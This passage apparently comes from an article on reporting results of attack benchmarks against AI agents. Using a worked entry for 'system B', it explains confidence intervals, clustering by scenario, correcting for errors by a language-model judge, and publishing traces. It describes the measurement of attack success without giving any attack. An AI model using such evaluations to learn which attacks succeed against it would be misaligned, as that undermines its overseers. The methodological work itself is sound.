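B's results are almost exactly what chance would produce if it were equally vulnerable in every category. In that case, there is a 96% chance that at least one category shows 0%, and a 68% chance that at least one shows 30% or more. A table that printed only the rates would seem to show three safe categories and one serious weakness, and sorting the categories from worst to best would make this false pattern look even more convincing. The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest because each category contains only two scenarios.

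Results for categories this small are better printed as "3 of 10" than "30%", with the categories kept in a fixed order and marked as too small to rank. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and for larger sets it groups statistically tied systems into bands. The cut-off of 15 is partly a judgement call. Hiding small categories completely would lose useful evidence in a security test, because a single success on a payment case proves that the attack can work if the trace confirms it, even though ten cases are too few to estimate precisely how often it works.

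Some authors already mark results this way. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compares ways of predicting whether an agent will succeed. It resamples whole tasks and calls the rankings in its main table "mostly unresolved". In one family of methods, 91 of 240 results were worse than chance, but only 21 of those had intervals entirely below the chance level. Without the intervals, readers could have taken all 91 as evidence that the methods were misleading.

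### A complete entry for system B

The entry below combines system B's results from the earlier sections, using the version in which its disagreements with system A cluster in a few scenarios. The last column lists what a reader can't learn from the 12% rate alone.

| | Entry for system B | Unknown from "12%" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Attacks succeeded on 12 of 100 cases (12%), with one attempt per case | How many cases there were, and whether the rate counts cases or attempts |
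| Interval without clustering | 7% to 20% (95%, Wilson) | How far chance could have moved the rate |
| Interval with clustering | 5% to 25% (95%, Wilson with 45 effective cases, assuming a correlation of 0.3 within the 20 scenarios) | How well the result applies to new scenarios |
| Judge | A language model that was right on 36 of 40 successes and 38 of 40 failures labelled by people. Corrected rate 8%, 95% interval 0% to 24% | How many of the 12 successes may be false |
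| Invalid runs | None of the 100 runs crashed or timed out | Whether some "failed attacks" were broken runs |
| Comparison with system A | A lost 20 of the same 100 cases. 11 cases broke only A and 3 broke only B. The difference is 8 points, with a 95% interval of −2.5 to 18.5 (clustered by scenario) | Whether B is safer than A |
| Traces | All 200 runs of A and B are in the benchmark's public repository, filed by case and scenario, with the scorer's code. Placeholders replace the text of unpublished attacks | Whether any of the verdicts are right |

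The interval for the corrected rate uses the same 45 effective cases, so it accounts for both shared scenarios and the judge's errors. If ten runs had timed out, the entry would also include the range from 12% to 22%.

The full entry is too long for one row of a leaderboard. A short version could read "12 of 100 cases (12%), 95% interval 5% to 25%, clustered by scenario", with a link to the full entry. It uses the wider interval because that one applies to new scenarios.

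Software can produce most of the entry. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agent programs save the settings and results of each run in a standard file. They suggest that leaderboards accept this file with each score. Li and colleagues' release checklist for PACE includes a notebook that rebuilds every table and interval from the saved results. With such a notebook, anyone who finds a wrong verdict in a trace can correct it and see how the rate and the interval change.
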